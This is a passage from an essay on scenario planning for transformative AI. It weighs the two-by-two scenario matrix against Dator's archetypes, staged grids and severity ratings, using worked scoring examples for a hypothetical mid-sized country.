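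Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each source used to contribute 1 unit of progress a year. To double the total from 2 to 4 without faster growth in computing power, better methods must contribute 3 units. Finding those methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays the same, tripling the rate of discovery takes about 3² = 9 times as much work. Cotra estimates 4 to 9 times, rising to perhaps 10 because the easiest ideas run out sooner.

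AI may have made models improve twice as fast, methods improve up to three times as fast, and researchers work ten times as fast. The answer to the centre's question could be yes or no, depending on which of these counts as "AI research". A team that adopts this signpost should say which quantity it means and who will measure it.

The second point matters because AI companies hold most of the evidence. Anthropic has its own early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published that view in November, almost four months later, after Anthropic had given it access to private data. A government relying on public indicators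 could have learned only then that the models might have crossed the threshold.

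## Whether two axes can represent transformative change

If events rule out one end of an axis, a team can redraw it. But some futurists think that no pair of axes can represent a change as large as the one advanced AI may bring. Andrew Curry, who compared the matrix with three other methods in 2009, has since turned against it. In *Giant Leap, or Too Little Too Late* (2023), published by Resilience, he writes that he has made more two-by-two scenarios than he can remember, and that they are "profoundly limiting" in more ways than he had time to list.

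Curry was talking about futures work in general. The case against using the matrix for transformative AI rests on five arguments that differ in scope. An argument may show only that a team picked poor axes, or it may count against any short list of futures.

### Axes named in today's terms

Workshop members rank the driving forces they can already name, but a transformation may change which forces matter. If it does, axes drawn from their ranking describe the world they know, and the scenarios exaggerate features of that world rather than depict a transformed one.

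An axis from low to high unemployment can fail to represent transformative change. The unemployment rate is the number of people looking for work divided by the number who have work or are looking for it. Suppose a country has 10 million workers and AI takes over the jobs of 6 million. If all 6 million keep looking, unemployment is 60%. If the government pays them a comfortable income from AI profits and they stop looking, unemployment is 0 ÷ 4 million = 0%, the same as in a boom when everyone has a job. If AI then takes the other 4 million jobs and those people stop looking too, the rate is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

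The share of adults in paid work could still be measured in that last world, but it would be zero whether those adults lived well or starved. By then, it would matter far more who owned the machines and what reasons a government had to listen to people whose taxes it no longer needed.

A 2009 comparison by Curry and Wendy Schultz lends this argument some support. *CLA 2.0* (Inayatullah and Milojević, 2015) reprints a version of it. The material concerned civil society in Britain and Ireland up to 2025. One axis of the matrix ran from top-down to bottom-up institutions, and the other from individual to shared identity. One of these axes was almost identical to an axis from an unrelated project for a development charity. The four scenarios mostly stayed at the level of the nation state, and the discussion produced "few flashes of insight".

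The Manoa method, which starts from at least three early signs of change, produced a stranger scenario. People stay healthy for so long that they no longer retire, younger workers wait longer for promotion, and the usual stages of life begin to disappear. The pilot was small, but the matrix would not have led anyone to ask about retirement.

Wright and Goodwin, in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, explain that teams choose familiar variables because planners' frames of reference are often too narrow or too rooted in the past. In one study they cite, Scottish textile makers saw other Scottish companies as their main competitors, although the most serious challenge came from abroad. Another researcher found that scenario teams kept choosing economic factors such as interest rates and exchange rates.

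The best reply is to define the axes in terms that would still make sense after the transformation. Frase's axes, abundance or scarcity and equality or hierarchy, would still apply after machines had taken every job. The mid-sized country's team did something similar when it defined livelihoods as income from jobs or any other source. Wright and Goodwin suggest building on human needs, which change much less than technology. A medieval scholar who could not have predicted the aeroplane could have guessed that people would still want to see distant relatives.

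Wright and Goodwin also propose working backwards from outcomes. The country's team would estimate the best and worst incomes its poorest citizens could have in 2035, then make both estimates more extreme and ask what could cause them. It would repeat this until members could write down why a result was implausible, and only then look for the forces behind the extremes. They cite evidence that people think of more causes when told to assume that an event has already happened. A team that began with "nobody has earned a wage for two years" would be less likely to choose unemployment as an axis.

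This argument therefore rules out badly named axes, such as employment, but not every matrix. The objection that remains applies to every method, because no list of variables, however long, can include one that nobody has thought of.

### Dator's four archetypes

A team can also reserve a place for transformation before it chooses any variables. Jim Dator, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, spent years collecting images of the future from company plans, political speeches, science fiction, opinion polls and his own students. Dator (2009), in *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, sorts them into four archetypes:

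- Continued growth is the official view of modern governments, in which the economy keeps expanding.
- Collapse follows from economic, environmental or other causes, and ends in a simpler society or in human extinction.
- Discipline arises when people find growth undesirable or unsustainable and organise society around survival, fair shares or a set of values.
- Transformation comes through technologies such as AI, robotics and genetic engineering, which change humanity itself into something "posthuman".

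Dator says the archetypes rest on different ideas of how the world works. They are not high and low settings of the same two variables. His groups usually look 20 to 50 years ahead, and each participant starts with only one future, which they must accept and try to live in. In August 2006 his centre turned four large rooms at a convention centre into four versions of Hawaii in 2050. More than 500 citizens spent 45 minutes in one room and then 45 in another.

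Planners can also use the archetypes at a desk. In a passage on the site of the Institute for the Future, an American research group, Dator takes the family as an example and asks what it would be like under each one. The same exercise might give the mid-sized country these four starting points:

| Archetype | Livelihoods and political voice in the country |
|---|---|
| Continued growth | AI makes workers more productive, and most people still live on wages and pay taxes |
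| Collapse | The AI systems behind banks and food supply fail, and emergency rule replaces elections |
| Discipline | The law reserves some work for people, and the country accepts lower output |
| Transformation | AI does nearly all work, and neither income nor influence comes through a job |

The archetypes widen the range of scenarios, since the country's matrix contains nothing like the second or third row. They also guarantee that transformation stays among the scenarios, even though people tend to reject extreme poles as unrealistic as a project goes on.

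But Dator's archetypes give transformation only one category, which is very little for a team that studies only transformation. If AI does most cognitive work by 2035, concentrated takeoff and dispersed takeoff could both count as Transformation, yet relying on foreign providers scores 1 in the first and 6 in the second. An AI catastrophe would go under Collapse, along with economic depressions and hurricanes. Dator also built the archetypes from images of the future that people already held, so they share some of the matrix's dependence on the present.

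Using four archetypes is also partly a choice. According to Curry and Schultz, an analysis at the Hawaii centre in the 1970s found six families of images. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) teaches a set in which a "New Equilibrium" replaces Discipline. UNDP describes these archetypes as a broader exploration than the matrix. They do cover a wider range of futures, but they don't explore any one future in more detail.

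### When capability outweighs the other axis

The second argument is that outcomes depend heavily on what AI can do. Control by a few suppliers might mean expensive office software in a slowdown, but in a takeoff it might let a few companies decide how other countries are governed. If capability changes what the second axis means and also matters far more, the grid is really a single scale from weak AI to strong AI.

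The British government office arranged its five 2026 scenarios by three levels of AI progress. Mengesha and colleagues compared their library of AI crises with these scenarios and judged that most of the crises implied a world closer to Take-Off than to Slow Burn. They also found that every crisis could occur in at least two of the five worlds, so AI capability alone did not determine which crises could occur.

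The country can test the argument with its own table of scores. The figures below show how much each plan's average score changes along each axis.

| Plan | From slowdown to takeoff | From concentrated to dispersed control |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on foreign AI providers | −3.0 | +4.0 |
| Build national computing capacity | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Public fund owning shares in AI firms | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Control matters at least as much as capability for all three plans, but the averages don't show how the two axes interact. Dispersed control raises the score for national computing from 4 to 7 in a takeoff but lowers it from 6 to 4 in a slowdown. The premise that the meaning of control depends on capability is correct, but it is a reason to draw a grid, because a list ordered by capability would leave out such combinations. The scores are illustrative, so they show only that the argument's conclusion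 doesn't follow from its premises. The conclusion may still be true for some countries.

The same technology can also have different effects in different societies. *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society* (Virmajoki and Laakkonen, 2024) proposes writing one set of scenarios for AI and another for its surroundings, then "injecting" the first into the second. For example, software that finds links between distant fields of research could start new collaborations in universities that have removed barriers between departments, but even excellent software would achieve little in universities that resist change. Three AI scenarios and four social ones would give 12 pairings, and a planner can vary each side in turn to see which makes more difference.

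The argument succeeds when the second axis stops mattering on one side of the grid, as the World Economic Forum's skills axis would if AI no longer needed direction. A team can then nest a matrix, which means drawing a second grid inside a single corner, with axes that matter only there. For the country, the natural corner is concentrated takeoff:

| Inside concentrated takeoff | Suppliers compete with one another | Suppliers act together |
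|---|---|---|
| **Their home government guarantees access** | Cheap and secure AI | Expensive but secure AI |
| **Their home government uses access as leverage** | Cheap AI that another state can cut off | Express Train |

The country would now have seven stories, four from this grid and one for each of the other three corners. If the four from this grid were equally likely, each would have a probability of 0.40 ÷ 4 = 0.10, the same as dispersed takeoff. Nesting can therefore make the stories more equal in probability when the corners of the original grid differ greatly. It also avoids having to invent a dispersed slowdown in which access to foreign AI is a matter of national survival.

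Nesting a grid in every corner would give 16 scenarios and lose the simplicity that attracted the team to the matrix. But a team can answer the second argument with just one or two nested grids. That argument applies only to pairs of axes where the second axis makes no difference at one end of the first.

### Several corners within one horizon

All four corners describe 2035, but the country might pass through several of them before then. Suppose it spends 2027 to 2029 in a dispersed slowdown. Two companies then automate their research, and the country spends the next four years in a concentrated takeoff. Downloadable models catch up, so the takeoff is dispersed in 2034 and 2035.

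A team that thinks only about the end point would file this future under dispersed takeoff, where national computing scores 7 and the other two plans score 6. If each score instead measures what a plan delivers for every year spent in a world, the averages over the nine years are:

- foreign providers: (3 × 8 + 4 × 1 + 2 × 6) ÷ 9 ≈ 4.4
- national computing: (3 × 4 + 4 × 4 + 2 × 7) ÷ 9 ≈ 4.7
- public fund: (3 × 5 + 4 × 5 + 2 × 6) ÷ 9 ≈ 5.2

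The fund is now the best plan. Even these averages overstate the value of foreign providers, because three good years don't get a family through the next four without an income.

The order and timing of events matter too. Virmajoki and Laakkonen imagine that physicists had made the atomic bomb possible in the early 1930s. It would have arrived during the Depression, as Germany prepared to rearm and Japan expanded in Asia, instead of at the end of a world war. The same weapon would probably have led to a very different century. Similarly, an AI takeoff in 2029 would come while the country's banks still had most of their office staff, but by 2034 they might not.

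This objection applies equally to morphological analysis, even when it lists 210 combinations rather than the four in a two-by-two grid. Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that the method produces end states rather than sequences of events, and many different sequences can lead to the same end state.

One reply is that each corner comes with a dated story, which can pass through other corners first. This works if the team treats the axes as an aid for starting the stories. A more thorough reply is to draw one grid for the years to 2030 and another for 2030 to 2035. The second grid can use different axes, and the team can draw a separate version for each outcome of the first. With four worlds per stage, two stages give 16 paths and three give 64, so the team would have to keep only those that call for different plans.

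When progress is fast, calendar dates are poor boundaries between stages, and events are safer. Virmajoki and Laakkonen use periods of up to 5 years, 5 to 15 years, and more than 15 years, and discuss AGI in the third period, but the British office's Take-Off scenario reaches AGI by 2030. Sarma and colleagues suggest using an event, rethinking assumptions about slow progress if AI systems automate more than half of AI research. They also warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

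Redrawing the grid is useful only if the country can still change its plans, and by then it may already have committed to a computing centre. The team therefore needs at least rough versions of the later grids at the start, to see which early commitments would be hard to undo.

The third argument holds against any set of end points, including a single matrix used that way, however good its axes, but not against a staged matrix or one whose stories follow the path year by year.

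### Planners who can move the axes

The leading AI developers choose how fast to train new models and whether to release them, and large governments choose whether to restrict chips or fund a race. Shell, by contrast, had no control over how much gas lay under France. Avin (2024) writes in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* that people are "not mere bystanders" in this technological revolution and will make the future themselves, through action or inaction. A matrix built on outside forces could make the choices of an AI developer or large government seem outside its control.

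The usual reply is to change the axes for each user. Capability and control suit the mid-sized country because it has little influence over either. A developer would need other axes, such as how quickly its competitors advance and whether governments will restrict the strongest models. A great power could use the difficulty of alignment as an axis, since no government can set that by decree.

This reply is right as far as it goes, but many forces that a large planner doesn't control still respond to what it does. Suppose a great power is choosing between a crash programme to build superintelligence and a policy of restraint, and its main uncertainty is whether a rival will race. It scores the plans as follows:

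| Plan | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 5 | 8 |
| Restraint | 2 | 9 |

If the rival races with a probability of 0.6 under either policy, the crash programme averages 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.2 and restraint averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.8. But suppose the crash programme raises that probability to 0.9 and restraint lowers it to 0.3. With the same scores in the table, the crash programme now averages 5.3 and restraint averages 6.9, so restraint becomes the better option.

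The dispute between supporters of the two plans then depends on how much the rival would respond. With the crash programme at 5.3, restraint is better only if it brings the probability of a race below about 0.53. Ordinary wind-tunnelling does not address this question because it tests every plan against the same fixed worlds.

Role-play handles a rival's responses better, because another person plays the rival and can react. Avin concludes that the field gives too little attention to realistic role-plays in which experts and others explore AI futures together, a conclusion that led to a game called Intelligence Rising. Wright and Goodwin cite a study in which university students acted out six conflicts and accurately forecast how they ended, despite having no experience of the roles they played. The study covered only six conflicts, and none involved a technology that might surpass its makers.

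Under the fourth argument, a matrix fails if its user can influence the outcomes on its axes. This is a small worry for the mid-sized country, although a group of such countries might shift the outcome on the control axis by jointly funding a strong open model. It is a serious worry for a leading developer or a great power, and it rules out most of the axes in the published AI matrices for them.

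### Outcomes nobody can reverse

The fifth argument is that treating scenarios equally misleads when some outcomes leave no chance to recover, such as human extinction or a small group's permanent hold on power. A grid gives each corner the same amount of space, and planners in the intuitive logics tradition avoid ranking scenarios by likelihood. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe this convention as treating all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible.

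The country's concentrated takeoff contains both kinds of outcome. Express Train is a bad future, but a later government could renegotiate or a new supplier might appear. In another story from the same corner, the owners of the strongest systems use them to make sure that nobody can ever remove them from power. Suppose the corner's probability of 0.40 divides into 0.38 for harm the country can recover from and 0.02 for harm it cannot. Recoverable harm costs 4 units a year for five years, or 20 units. Permanent harm costs the same 4 units a year for a century, or 400 units. The expected losses are:

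- recoverable: 0.38 × 20 = 7.6
- permanent: 0.02 × 400 = 8

The 2% chance of a permanent outcome deserves as much attention as the 38% possibility, and extinction would be worse still. The permanent outcome would matter less to someone who gives less weight to distant years. But a team that writes one story for each corner of the matrix will probably choose the likelier outcome and leave out the permanent one.

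Dator's archetypes don't solve this problem. Dator insists that the four have equal probabilities in the long run, and that none is a best or worst case, since every disaster has winners and many people would welcome a simpler life. The second claim may be fair for the end of consumerism, but it can't be right for extinction, which he puts under the same heading and which has no winners. The claim of equal probability is weak too, because it depends on how finely someone divides the futures. Dator used five scenarios in a space exercise for students, and two were versions of continued growth. Students who treated all five as equally likely would have given growth a probability of 0.4 and each of the others 0.2.

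The best reply is to record severity separately. Mengesha and colleagues rate each AI crisis as national, globally catastrophic or existential. One of their decision rules, "existential-tail insurance", protects only against the worst cases. In their pilot, the capabilities that only existential crises required were all ways of containing AI's computing power, models, deployment and surrounding infrastructure. A government could fund this short list without first agreeing on how likely the crises are, but the list is tentative because the pilot classed only seven scenarios as existential.

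Some catastrophes would never enter a matrix. Wright and Goodwin note that the intuitive logics method excludes events that nobody can link to the present by a chain of causes, such as a large meteor strike. They recommend a separate portfolio of crises, chosen to demand different responses. They concede that preparing for everything is unaffordable, so they would spend the money on flexible options.

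The fifth argument applies to scenario sets of any size that planners present as equals, including Dator's four and the British office's five. It is the easiest of the five to answer, because a team can keep its two axes and note beside each scenario how bad the outcome would be and whether anyone could undo it.

### Practitioners who have left the matrix and those who keep it

Curry now extends his complaint to scenarios of every kind. In his 2023 talk he argues that they fit poorly with how organisations make decisions, and that the step from scenarios to action looks like magic to colleagues who were not in the room. He usually recommends a "futures landscape" instead, which describes the main domains of one emerging future, including its contradictions. He finds people can explain it to others more easily.

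That is plausible, and he has run such projects for more than 20 years, but he offers no comparison to support it. A landscape would also suit the mid-sized country badly, because its officials do not know whether AI will take off, and a single picture would encourage them to settle the question too early.

Others still use scenarios but no longer rely on two axes. Policy Horizons Canada's *Scenarios and Results* (2016), a training module from the Canadian government's foresight centre, lists the matrix among other scenario methods and calls it the simplest. Without singling out the matrix, the module reports that many users become frustrated with the limits of several of these methods on complex subjects. The centre combines parts of several methods to include more driving forces. Each extra force adds a fixed amount of work rather than multiplying it, but the module still advises teams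 to keep only the most disruptive ones.

The matrix has many defenders. UNDP teaches it as a "structured and efficient" technique alongside the archetypes. PA Consulting's *Getting the future under control* treats Frase's four futures as proof that a basic tool can be valuable, but faults them for having no time horizon. The consultancy Serious Insights says in *The Scenario Planning Matrix* that building the matrix is the hardest part of scenario planning to teach, because it draws on practical knowledge that is hard to put into words. If so, some of the method's failures are due to users' lack of skill. This helps answer arguments about badly chosen axes, but not the objections to end points or to equal boxes.

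Curry was less critical of the matrix in 2009. He and Schultz found that it produced comparable worlds that seemed to cover much of the future, although they called this coverage "partly an illusion" that could hide disruptive change. They advised combining methods. They thought most matrix workshops would improve by borrowing a question from causal layered analysis about who is privileged and who is silenced in each world, which had produced clearer answers than their own discussion of winners and losers. For the country, this question would draw attention to people who had never had a job to lose, such as carers, whom an axis about work leaves out.

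The most modest defence is that the grid is only a prompt for discussion. FoAM's guide *Scenario Methods* describes the best moment of a workshop as the one when people recognise the scenarios as caricatures of their own present and begin to see a confused situation more clearly. If that is the purpose, a grid need not represent transformative change, and the first three arguments become much weaker.

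However, a team that defends its grid as a prompt can't also claim that a plan is robust because it passed in all four corners, since nobody has argued that the corners cover what might happen. Extreme poles can also skew the discussion. Avin warns of a pattern in debates about technology of focusing only on utopias and dystopias, which leaves the large space between them unexplored. The fifth argument still applies, because if the prompt leaves out permanent outcomes, the discussion will too.

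The country could use the two-by-two matrix for a morning of debate among ministers and a different tool for scoring plans. The officials who score the plans would use scenarios that unfold in stages, drawn from a longer list, with the irreversible outcomes marked.
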